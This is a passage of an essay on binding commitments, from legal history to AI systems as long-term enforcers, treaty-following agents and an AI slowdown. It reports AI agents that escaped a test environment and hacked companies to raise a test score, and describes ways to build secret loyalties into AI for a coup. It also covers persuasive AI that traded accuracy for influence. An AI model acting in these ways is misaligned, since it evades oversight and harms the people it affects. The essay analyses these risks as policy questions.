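Law warns that scholars have paid much less attention to overcommitment than to commitments that give way. Overcommitment means being held to a commitment after changes in circumstances or knowledge have made it harmful. He imagines a country that bans divorce and imprisons adulterers. Marriage vows there would be highly credible, but people might be afraid to marry at all. Governments can feel the same fear. Law suggests that national courts in Europe may have made it easier for countries to join more closely by insisting on their right to check the European Union's powers, since countries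 then had less reason to worry about what they were joining.

His main example is a bridge. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter of Dartmouth College, because a charter was a contract that bound the state. Investors could now trust a state's promises, so states could get roads and canals built by granting charters to private companies. This became a problem when railways arrived, because a turnpike company could block the railway that would replace it if its old charter gave it a monopoly.

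The Court faced this problem in 1837. Massachusetts had chartered a company to build a toll bridge over the Charles River, and the company had made a fortune. The state later chartered a second bridge about 260 feet away, which would become free once its builders had earned a fixed return. The owners of the first bridge sued. Justice Story thought that if they lost, nobody would risk money on a state's promise again. Chief Justice Taney, writing for the majority, feared that if they won, the country would be "thrown back to the improvements of the last century". He ruled against the owners because a state gives up power only where its contract does so unmistakably, and the first charter had never mentioned a monopoly.

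The decision freed the state from a promise it had probably meant to make, without giving future investors a reason to stay away, since they could insist on explicit terms. But Law observes that a court can use such a trick only once, because the next investor will have read the judgment. The decision also gave the owners of the first bridge no compensation for relying on the promise as everyone had understood it.

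### Emergencies

The saying that the Constitution is not a suicide pact expresses the same worry. It comes from a 1949 case in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a priest whose speech had set off a riot in Chicago. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, warning that without some practical wisdom the Court would turn the Bill of Rights "into a suicide pact". Jefferson had made the same point earlier. He doubted that the Constitution allowed him to buy Louisiana from France in 1803, bought it anyway, and later wrote that to lose the country by keeping scrupulously to the written law would be to lose the law itself.

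Senator Stockton also used the image of suicide, but to defend constitutional limits. He said that people put on constitutional chains so that they would not "die by a suicidal hand in the day of their frenzy". Jackson feared that such limits could stop a society from saving itself, while Stockton feared that a society without them could destroy itself. Both dangers are real, so the saying that the Constitution is not a suicide pact cannot decide a case by itself. The Supreme Court repeated it in 1963 but still ruled against the government, which had been stripping draft evaders of their citizenship.

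The usual remedy is an exception for emergencies. An exception is most useful if someone else can check the need, as with the woman who might need her savings for medical treatment, and for whom binding stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a real need reached 2/7. Ulysses could not have used such an exception, because he would have announced an emergency as soon as he heard the song.

The US Constitution lets the government suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment, in cases of rebellion or invasion, but it does not specify who may do so. When the Civil War began, Lincoln authorised the suspension himself. Chief Justice Taney objected that only Congress had the power, and Lincoln asked whether he should let "all the laws, but one" go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. There was certainly a rebellion, but Lincoln decided what it required, and his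 decision increased his own power.

The consequences were much worse in Germany under the Weimar constitution, whose Article 48 let the president take emergency measures to restore public order, including suspending basic rights. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, President Hindenburg used it at the request of Adolf Hitler's government to suspend free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The decree remained in force until 1945.

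The debt brake also has an exception, for natural disasters and unusual emergencies beyond the state's control, which a simple majority of the Bundestag's members can invoke. The government used it to borrow during the pandemic, then moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights into a climate fund for later years. In November 2023 the constitutional court struck this down, holding that emergency borrowing must be connected to the emergency and that parliament cannot save it for use after the year in which it declared the emergency. The court, as executor, left the exception in place but stopped the government from using it to get around the rule. Its judges were independent enough to upset the government's budget and had no power to spend the money themselves.

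Lawmakers can also make an exception harder to extend the longer it lasts. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Courts can also rule on whether the emergency was valid. These safeguards work against a government that tries to keep its emergency powers after the danger has passed. They are weaker when more than 60 per cent of the Assembly panics, and weaker still if the judges panic too.

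## AI systems as enforcers of long-term commitments

All the enforcers so far have been people, who may panic along with everyone else, give in to threats or die before the commitment ends. Some writers think AI systems could do the job better. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the boldest version of this claim. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, to ban certain weapons or to make everyone revere a particular religion. The paper mainly claims that someone could build such an institution, not that anyone will.

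### Storing a goal

A written rule preserves only part of what its writers wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought of a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders with AGI could store a mind as well as a text, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. Later officials could ask it new questions.

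Stored data can decay, but keeping several copies protects it. Suppose custodians compare their copies of a record once a year, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having a particular binary digit wrong. If they keep three copies and go with the majority, they get the digit wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With nine copies, the error rate falls to about once in 80 million. With fifteen copies and yearly repairs, the chance of losing the digit within a million years is below one in a million. This is Condorcet's theorem with copies in place of voters, and it also assumes that errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the custodians would need to keep copies in many places.

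### Keeping the institution loyal

An institution also needs staff who will pursue the stored goal, and human staff have ambitions of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think designers could eventually build AI staff with fewer competing desires, though they accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its designers intend. They expect that enough time and money would solve a lasting institution's version of this problem. Its AI systems would need to be only about as capable as people. If the institution were powerful enough to stop rivals from using anything better, it could also use slow and expensive methods. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since a system that guards against weapons of mass destruction can disagree with its founders about borderline cases and still prevent the worst ones.

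A system that starts out loyal may change, because it has to keep learning about the world and what it learns could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give little power to systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution would often reset systems doing routine work to an earlier, tested state. To decide a hard question, it would start a fresh copy of the original judge and tell the copy only what it needed to know. Since the briefing might be slanted, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer.

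Some arguments might still lead copy after copy away from the founders' values. A sufficiently cautious institution could respond by keeping those arguments from its systems and, if it had the power, from everyone else. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy and then technology so that its judges never faced an unfamiliar question. Bridget did the same on a small scale when she locked up her library. The institution would keep its commitment but lose the means of finding out whether the commitment was a mistake.

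### What could still end it

States have usually fallen to foreign enemies, internal rebellion, the deaths of their leaders or the spread of new ideas and technologies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run world government could avoid most of these. It would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and its AI staff would not age, so it would not face a succession struggle. It is unclear how much removing succession would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would last only four years longer.

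Coups succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI forces would do neither. Natural disasters are rarely global, and an institution with copies of everything in many places could rebuild after a local one. The main remaining threats are an encounter with an alien civilisation and, eventually, running out of usable resources. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure whether hackers could do more damage if power were so centralised.

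They are more confident about some steps than others:

| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Founders can store detailed goals without errors | The argument seems solid |
| AI staff can be made loyal and kept loyal | Somewhat less certain |
| A dominant institution can survive disasters and rivals | The argument seems solid |
| It could last millions of years on Earth | Especially confident, because it could stagnate |
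| It could last trillions of years | More likely than not, aliens aside |

The step about loyalty is the most speculative. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. The claim about rivals assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and a coalition that wanted to enforce a single treaty would start with nothing like that. If the surest way to last millions of years is to stagnate, very few commitments would satisfy the premise of proportion.

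Founders could make an institution stable for a few decades, and their successors could extend that to centuries as the technology improved. A people might then become bound gradually, without ever making a considered judgment that could have authority over later ones. Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend fixing values this way, but they think it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

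### Devices for a deal between rivals

The same technology might help rivals who distrust each other. The main example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows who would win a race for them. If one side later became sure it could take nearly everything, it would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority could stop it.

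Governments that make an agreement could each build AI systems that enforce it against themselves. A government might install systems able to do so much damage to its own side that its leaders would gain nothing by cheating. It could also let AI systems decide when to retaliate against the other side, so that a breach would be punished even when punishment no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had destroyed the country's leadership, but thinks AI systems could be much less crude because they could match the response to the size of the breach.

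A promise to retaliate deters only those who believe it, just as the house buyer's bet was useless until he showed it to the seller. The two governments would therefore have to inspect each other's systems. During the Cold War, satellites and on-site inspections helped each side check the other's nuclear arsenal. Checking that an AI system would act against the government that built it is much harder. Forethought acknowledges that inspecting the enforcers only moves the original problem one step back. A government that can hide a breach of the agreement may also be able to hide a fault in the system meant to detect breaches.

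Building one enforcer together might avoid some of this. Forethought describes an impartial military, strong enough to deter either side and controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. No such force has been feasible before, because whoever captured an army that could restrain great powers would gain enormous power. Forethought thinks an AI-run force could be different, since both sides would design its motives and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. This depends on the step Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about. If the designers did make the force impossible to tamper with, they would also be unable to correct a mistake in its instructions, and an army they could not disband might hold both countries to a harmful bargain.

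Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether such a deal could work, though more hopeful than not. The governments would have to agree before anyone had much experience with the devices, and their leaders might find the arrangement too strange to trust.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more modest proposal concerns AI agents that do ordinary work for a government or company but refuse to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who point out that human agents must already obey the law, whatever their employers want. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend this to relations between states in the Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025). The agents they propose would follow a government's instructions unless these conflicted with a particular treaty.

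Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and a ministry tells an agent to map the weaknesses of a foreign grid. The agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for parts of the treaty that the task might breach.
2. It works out the plausible readings of those parts.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
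4. It estimates the risk that the task is a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

The proposal partly responds to a danger that AI agents would create. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. Others hold back because they fear foreign sanctions, or prosecution under the next government. An AI agent that was loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would have none of these reasons to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that courts are a weak check on governments after the event, since officials may have legal immunity or expect a pardon. They conclude that agents working for governments most need limits that apply before they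 act.

If the agents refused to breach the treaty, states would need fewer intrusive inspections. But each state would still have to verify that the other was using the promised agents. The agents' legal judgment is also in doubt. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves thought the agents of 2025 too unreliable for the task. They also warn that an agent may prefer whatever reading suits its own government, in which case each side's agents could find that the other side had broken the treaty.

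### The letter and the purpose

Ulysses's crew could meet the premise of execution because their orders were simple and covered only the short voyage past the Sirens. An AI system enforcing the 3,000-year ban on digging would face events that nobody foresaw. If a container started to leak and engineers wanted to dig it up for repair, an enforcer that applied the ban literally would stop them, and the waste would poison the people the ban was meant to protect.

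Following the letter of a rule can also make it too weak. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that if a treaty lists forbidden acts without explaining their purpose, agents may find loopholes. An agent might even reason that it is exempt because the treaty binds only states. One remedy is a much longer treaty that covers many more situations, since AI agents can read thousands of pages quickly. But longer texts contain more contradictions, and drafters still cannot cover situations they have not imagined.

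The other remedy is to have the enforcer consider the rule's purpose. International law requires lawyers to interpret a treaty in the light of its "object and purpose", and Maas and Olasunkanmi want treaties to state their aims clearly so that AI agents can do the same. Such an enforcer would let the engineers dig, but only after deciding that the leak was more dangerous than the repair. The next year it might decide that the safest course was to move everyone out of the region. It would be exercising the kind of judgment Waldron objected to in courts, but without the checks that courts face. Judges on Germany's constitutional court, for example, serve a single twelve-year term. New judges can overrule old ones, and legislators can amend most of the constitution if they dislike a ruling.

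The fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues propose would deliberately remove this turnover among judges. If the drafters of the British North America Act had left such a judge behind, it would almost certainly have told Emily Murphy that women could not sit in the Canadian Senate. The Privy Council ruled that they could, because its members were not the people who had drafted the Act in 1867.

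There is some early evidence about how AI systems judge. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a simulated appeal in a war crimes case in which precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students responded the same way, but professional judges did not. Whether GPT-4o's response is a fault depends on what one wants from a judge, and one experiment with an old model is weak evidence about later ones.

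People could keep a human court in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss agents that decide whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. When new judges change the law, the prediction changes too, so the agent does not preserve the opinions of any one generation. An agent that obeys current law entrenches nothing, since the legislature can change that law. But if the court or the legislature panics, the agent will obey the resulting rulings or laws. To prevent that, the founders would have to make the enforcer independent of living judges and legislators, who could then not correct it.

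### What slack is worth

Human enforcers have often softened bad rules long before anyone repealed them. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings even when they were worth more. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, could not get clear orders about the growing crowd, and he opened the gate. An AI system that applied the rules as written would have condemned the thieves to death and kept the gate shut.

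Lax enforcement can also undermine good rules. At the trial of the Athenian generals, every presiding officer except Socrates gave in to the crowd's threats. An AI system in their place would have had no reason to fear prosecution, and the generals might have lived.

Whether slack does more good than harm depends on how well people use it. Suppose officials waive a rule in half of the cases where applying it would do harm, but also in a tenth of the cases where applying it would do good, and that the stakes are the same in every case. If h is the share of cases in which the rule does harm, slack is better than strict enforcement when

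0.5h > 0.1(1 − h)

which means that h must be above 1/6. A carefully written new rule may do harm in one case out of twenty, and strict enforcement is then better. As the world changes, the rule will fit fewer and fewer cases, and if it does harm in one case out of three, people are better off with the lenient officials. An enforcer that never tires or relents is therefore most useful soon after people adopt a rule, and most dangerous centuries later. Much also depends on the officials. If they waive the rule for their friends, and so just as often where it does good as where it does harm, slack is worth having only when the rule does harm in more than half of all cases.

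Participants at the workshop on law-following AI had similar worries about perfect enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent it even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. If regulators checked every website automatically against European data protection law, rules that they now rarely enforce would apply everywhere, perhaps more harshly than the legislators intended. AI agents should therefore probably not obey every law perfectly. But then a few designers would have to decide in advance how much disobedience to allow, a choice that thousands of jurors, clerks and police officers now make case by case.

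Disobedience also brings bad laws before the courts. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's 1879 ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state almost never enforced it. Later that year Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and police arrested them. They appealed their convictions, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban. If the clinic had depended on AI agents that refused to break the law, there might have been no convictions to appeal.

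On the other hand, strict enforcement can make people notice how bad a law is. President Ulysses S. Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed. This works only if people can repeal the law. If it is entrenched, they will notice the harm but be unable to stop it. Their last resort has often been that the soldiers and officials rulers depend on may stop cooperating. Finnveden and colleagues count such defections among the causes of instability that AI could remove, but people have also got rid of tyrants that way.

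Designers can restore some flexibility. Forethought suggests that agreements could expire, or cover only the next twenty years or so, with a promise to negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. However, an expiry date may lead each side to race to be stronger when talks resume, and the original deal might collapse as a result.

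The parties could also agree that their deal is void if a future AI model finds that it was badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish a decision that was poor, given what the parties could have known, from a reasonable one that turned out badly. Because the model would interpret the agreement and could cancel it, the parties would need to trust its judgment as much as the enforcer's.

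## Weakness, panic and capture in the transition to advanced AI

A goddess told Ulysses that he would lose his judgment. A civilization that wants to bind itself before advanced AI arrives has to predict its own lapse from history, experiments and argument, and then show that it judges better now than it will later. Evidence that AI is dangerous does not show this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Even if he is right, a civilization has no reason to bind itself unless it also expects to handle the danger badly.

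### Developers who say they would go slower if others did

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it in full.

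The letter warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Many of the signers were senior, but by a count that Mowshowitz quotes, they made up only about 10 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google.

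Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and in September he called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

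In November, Anthropic took some small further steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to help improve later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

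These developers say that they should go slower, but they keep racing because their rivals do. This differs from weakness of will, because Ulysses wanted to stay with the Sirens while he heard them, whereas these developers reject the race even while they are running it. They are more like a cyclist who takes drugs because his rivals do and wishes throughout that nobody did. If he alone gave up drugs, he would just lose the race, so he needs drug testing for every rider.

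Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to slow down. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if they slowed down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies. A company that binds itself to slow down alone gets 1 while its rival gets 4, which is roughly why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An agreement that binds both companies to slow down gives each of them 3.

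Some developers would rank the outcomes differently. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compares the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A company that believed this would not want to race even against a rival that had slowed down, because the winner might die along with everyone else. It would swap the 3 and the 4 in the table, and then slow down whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Companies with these preferences mainly need to see what the others are doing, and evaluators inside each company could tell them. Under the first ranking, each company would still gain by cheating on an agreement to slow down, so the companies would also need someone to punish cheating.

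Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access the companies promised, in order to protect intellectual property.

Governments have the same problem, since each can cite the other as a reason not to slow down. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentator's newsletter, notes that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that Anthropic had already concluded in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to agree. Its loose model for such an agreement was the treaties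 on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Over thousands of years, competition can take the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. A band that swore never to farm would have lost its land to neighbours who farmed. Assadi thinks three things could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or defences so good that a community can ignore its competitors. One community's promise to restrain itself is not among them. But competitive pressure leaves some room for choice. Assadi notes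 that modern countries keep up many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels.

Competition also leaves AI companies more room to slow down than they sometimes claim. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage in September when it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. And if competition were all that stopped the companies from slowing down, they should welcome laws that restrained everyone. Yet Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI may have had other objections to those proposals, but lobbying against rules that would bind its competitors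 too invites doubt about any claim that only competition stops it from slowing down.

Money is the obvious temptation. Quartz reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it now has more investors it could disappoint. Distinguishing temptation from competitive pressure requires knowing what a company would do if all its rivals slowed down. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because he expects great benefits and thinks AI can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. Someone who still opposed a pause for the other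 reasons would be disagreeing with his critics about whether a pause is worth having, which is neither weakness nor entrapment.

On the public evidence, the race is mainly a collective action problem, though ordinary greed plays some part. The developers' statements support the case for a treaty, a law that covers every company, or inspections that let rivals trust each other. These are commitments of Schelling's kind, which work by changing what others do. The statements give much less support to the claim that civilization is about to lose its judgment.

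### How governments behave in emergencies

After an AI disaster, a government might seize every data centre in the country within a week, or it might drop its safety rules to build a defence before its enemies did. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, worries about the second. He compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

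Panic is easier to predict than most things about AI, because governments have a long record of it. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes into camps. In 1988 Congress apologised and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. This looks like a lapse by a single agent, since the government acted out of fear and later condemned what it had done by principles it already held at the time.

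Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Countries in deep trouble may both declare emergencies and lose their democracy, so the emergency need not be the cause. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, studied natural disasters and found that, after accounting for severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

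A government looking for a pretext already knows what it wants and is taking an opportunity, not panicking. Every year for more than four decades, American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, long after any panic would have passed. A compulsory delay helps a frightened government, but it barely hinders one that wants a pretext, because that government can wait.

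The AI incidents of 2026 produced little panic of either sort. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Axios reports that this jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry for the first time. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, the pause came from OpenAI rather than the government, and when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

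Amodei says the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The limited harm also makes it a poor guide to what a government would do after an AI system had killed thousands of people. The evidence from AI so far suggests too little reaction, and a rule against panic could make that worse. If the swarm that Amodei fears began to spread across the internet, it might finish spreading before a legislature's waiting period ended.

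### Seizing power and changing minds

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group could use AI to take over a state. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with AI systems loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later adopted. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. The reasoning is careful, but it concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet, so it supports a weaker prediction than the record of emergencies does.

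A coup also takes the choice away from the people who suffer it, rather than leading them to choose badly. Rules that divide control of military AI among several institutions mainly restrain whoever might want to seize it, so they can be justified without the story of Ulysses, just as a law against treason can. The story becomes relevant if people hand over power willingly because AI systems or their owners have talked them into it.

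There is experimental evidence that AI can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models were most convincing when they included many facts and pieces of evidence in their answers, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them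 less accurate.

Persuading someone to give to charity or change her mind about a tax falls far short of controlling a government. Voters also hear from more than one side, and rival AI systems might offset each other's influence. The experiments matter more for understanding how capture would seem to the person captured. Someone persuaded by an AI system's facts will think she has learned something, and often she will be right. The Sirens, too, promised that every sailor who listened would leave wiser. If her facts are false, others may be able to show that she has been misled, but they can't infer it from her change of mind.

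A dispute within Anthropic shows how hard the distinction may become to draw. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites an Axios report that some employees now expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people) rather than fight to keep it. Amodei rejects the idea that people should give up their free will to AI, and has disputed the report. If a future electorate voted for such a transfer after years of talking to AI advisers, opponents would call it capture, while supporters would say that people had thought about it longer than anyone before them.

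### Whether people are sober now

People who want to hold others to a commitment later have to show that they are the better judges. Ulysses gave his orders before he could hear the Sirens, but people making commitments about AI already face temptation. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a third of American wealth depends on those shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to giving him so much power over the pace of AI, because Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell its shares. Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

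People who are already tempted can still bind themselves sensibly if the rule works against the temptation, as when a drinker hands over her car keys after her second glass. Anthropic's 14-day wait burdens the company, which counts in favour of the wait. Today's AI companies would be the wrong people to write a rule giving themselves permanent rights over what their systems produce, because it would require no sacrifice from them.

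The other objection is that people may soon know much more. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If research on other subjects speeds up too, people will discover that more of their beliefs about AI, and perhaps about ethics, are wrong.

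Suppose that in some period there is a 20 per cent chance that people will try to drop a rule because of a lapse, and a 5 per cent chance that they will try because they have learned something. An attempt to drop the rule is then four times as likely to come from a lapse as from learning. If faster research raises the chance of learning to 30 per cent, the probability that an attempt comes from learning rises to 60 per cent. With stakes like those of the woman deciding whether to lock up her savings, binding stops being worthwhile once the chance of a good reason reaches 2/7, or about 29 per cent. But persuasive AI may make lapses more common as well. If their chance also rises to 30 per cent, the two causes are equally likely, and an enforcer cannot tell which one is at work from the fact that people want to be released.

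The case for slowing down assumes that people will judge better later than they do now. Amodei wants more time so that researchers can learn how to build AI safely and the public can decide how to use it. Ulysses, by contrast, bound himself because he expected his judgment to get worse.

### What it is worth not to know who will win

People today do not know which country or company will end up ahead, and this ignorance may improve their agreements. Forethought works out how much the United States and China could gain from it.

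Suppose that each country has an even chance of winning a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Both countries value resources on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase is worth the same amount:

u(r) = log₁₀(r)

Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

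More generally, if the United States has a probability p of winning, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units and China no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus they can bargain over is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both receive their minimum.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
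| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an even split to the gamble if the chance of an American victory is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, the likely winner wants more than half.

Waiting makes a deal less valuable. Suppose the odds are even today, and news will move them to 90 per cent in favour of one country or the other by next year, but neither knows which. The surplus is 9,800 now and will be 6,016 next year in either case. The same holds if one country is already ahead. If its odds are 90 per cent now and news is equally likely to move them to 81 or 99 per cent, the surplus will be about 8,260 or 879. The average is about 4,570, which is less than the 6,016 available now. Forethought shows that this is true in general, because the surplus falls faster as the odds become lopsided than it rises as they even out.

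This argument for committing early differs from Ulysses's because nobody expects to become weak, frightened or corrupt. The winner who later wants to keep everything will be thinking clearly and will know something that neither side knew when they signed. The two sides have reason to commit early because neither yet knows who will win. Similarly, a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes, but she doesn't need to distrust the judgment she will have if it never does. The argument therefore requires that both parties gain from the deal and that it can be enforced, but not that earlier judgment is better.

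The size of the gain also depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. With a square-root scale, the gamble is worth about 2,550 certain units, so an even split is only about twice as good. A leader who valued every unit equally would very slightly prefer the gamble, which yields 5,000.5 units on average. Most people would be content with half of an enormous fortune, but a leader who wanted to spread one doctrine as widely as possible might not be. The deal also divides the future between two governments, so citizens of Brazil or Nigeria would be no better off unless those governments chose to include them.

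Forethought likens this situation to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The resemblance is partial, since governments already have some idea who is ahead. Not knowing who will win also supports only certain commitments. It gives both sides a reason to share power and protect whoever loses, but not to settle what people should value, because they lack knowledge about that question and waiting would help them learn more.

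### Deciding too early

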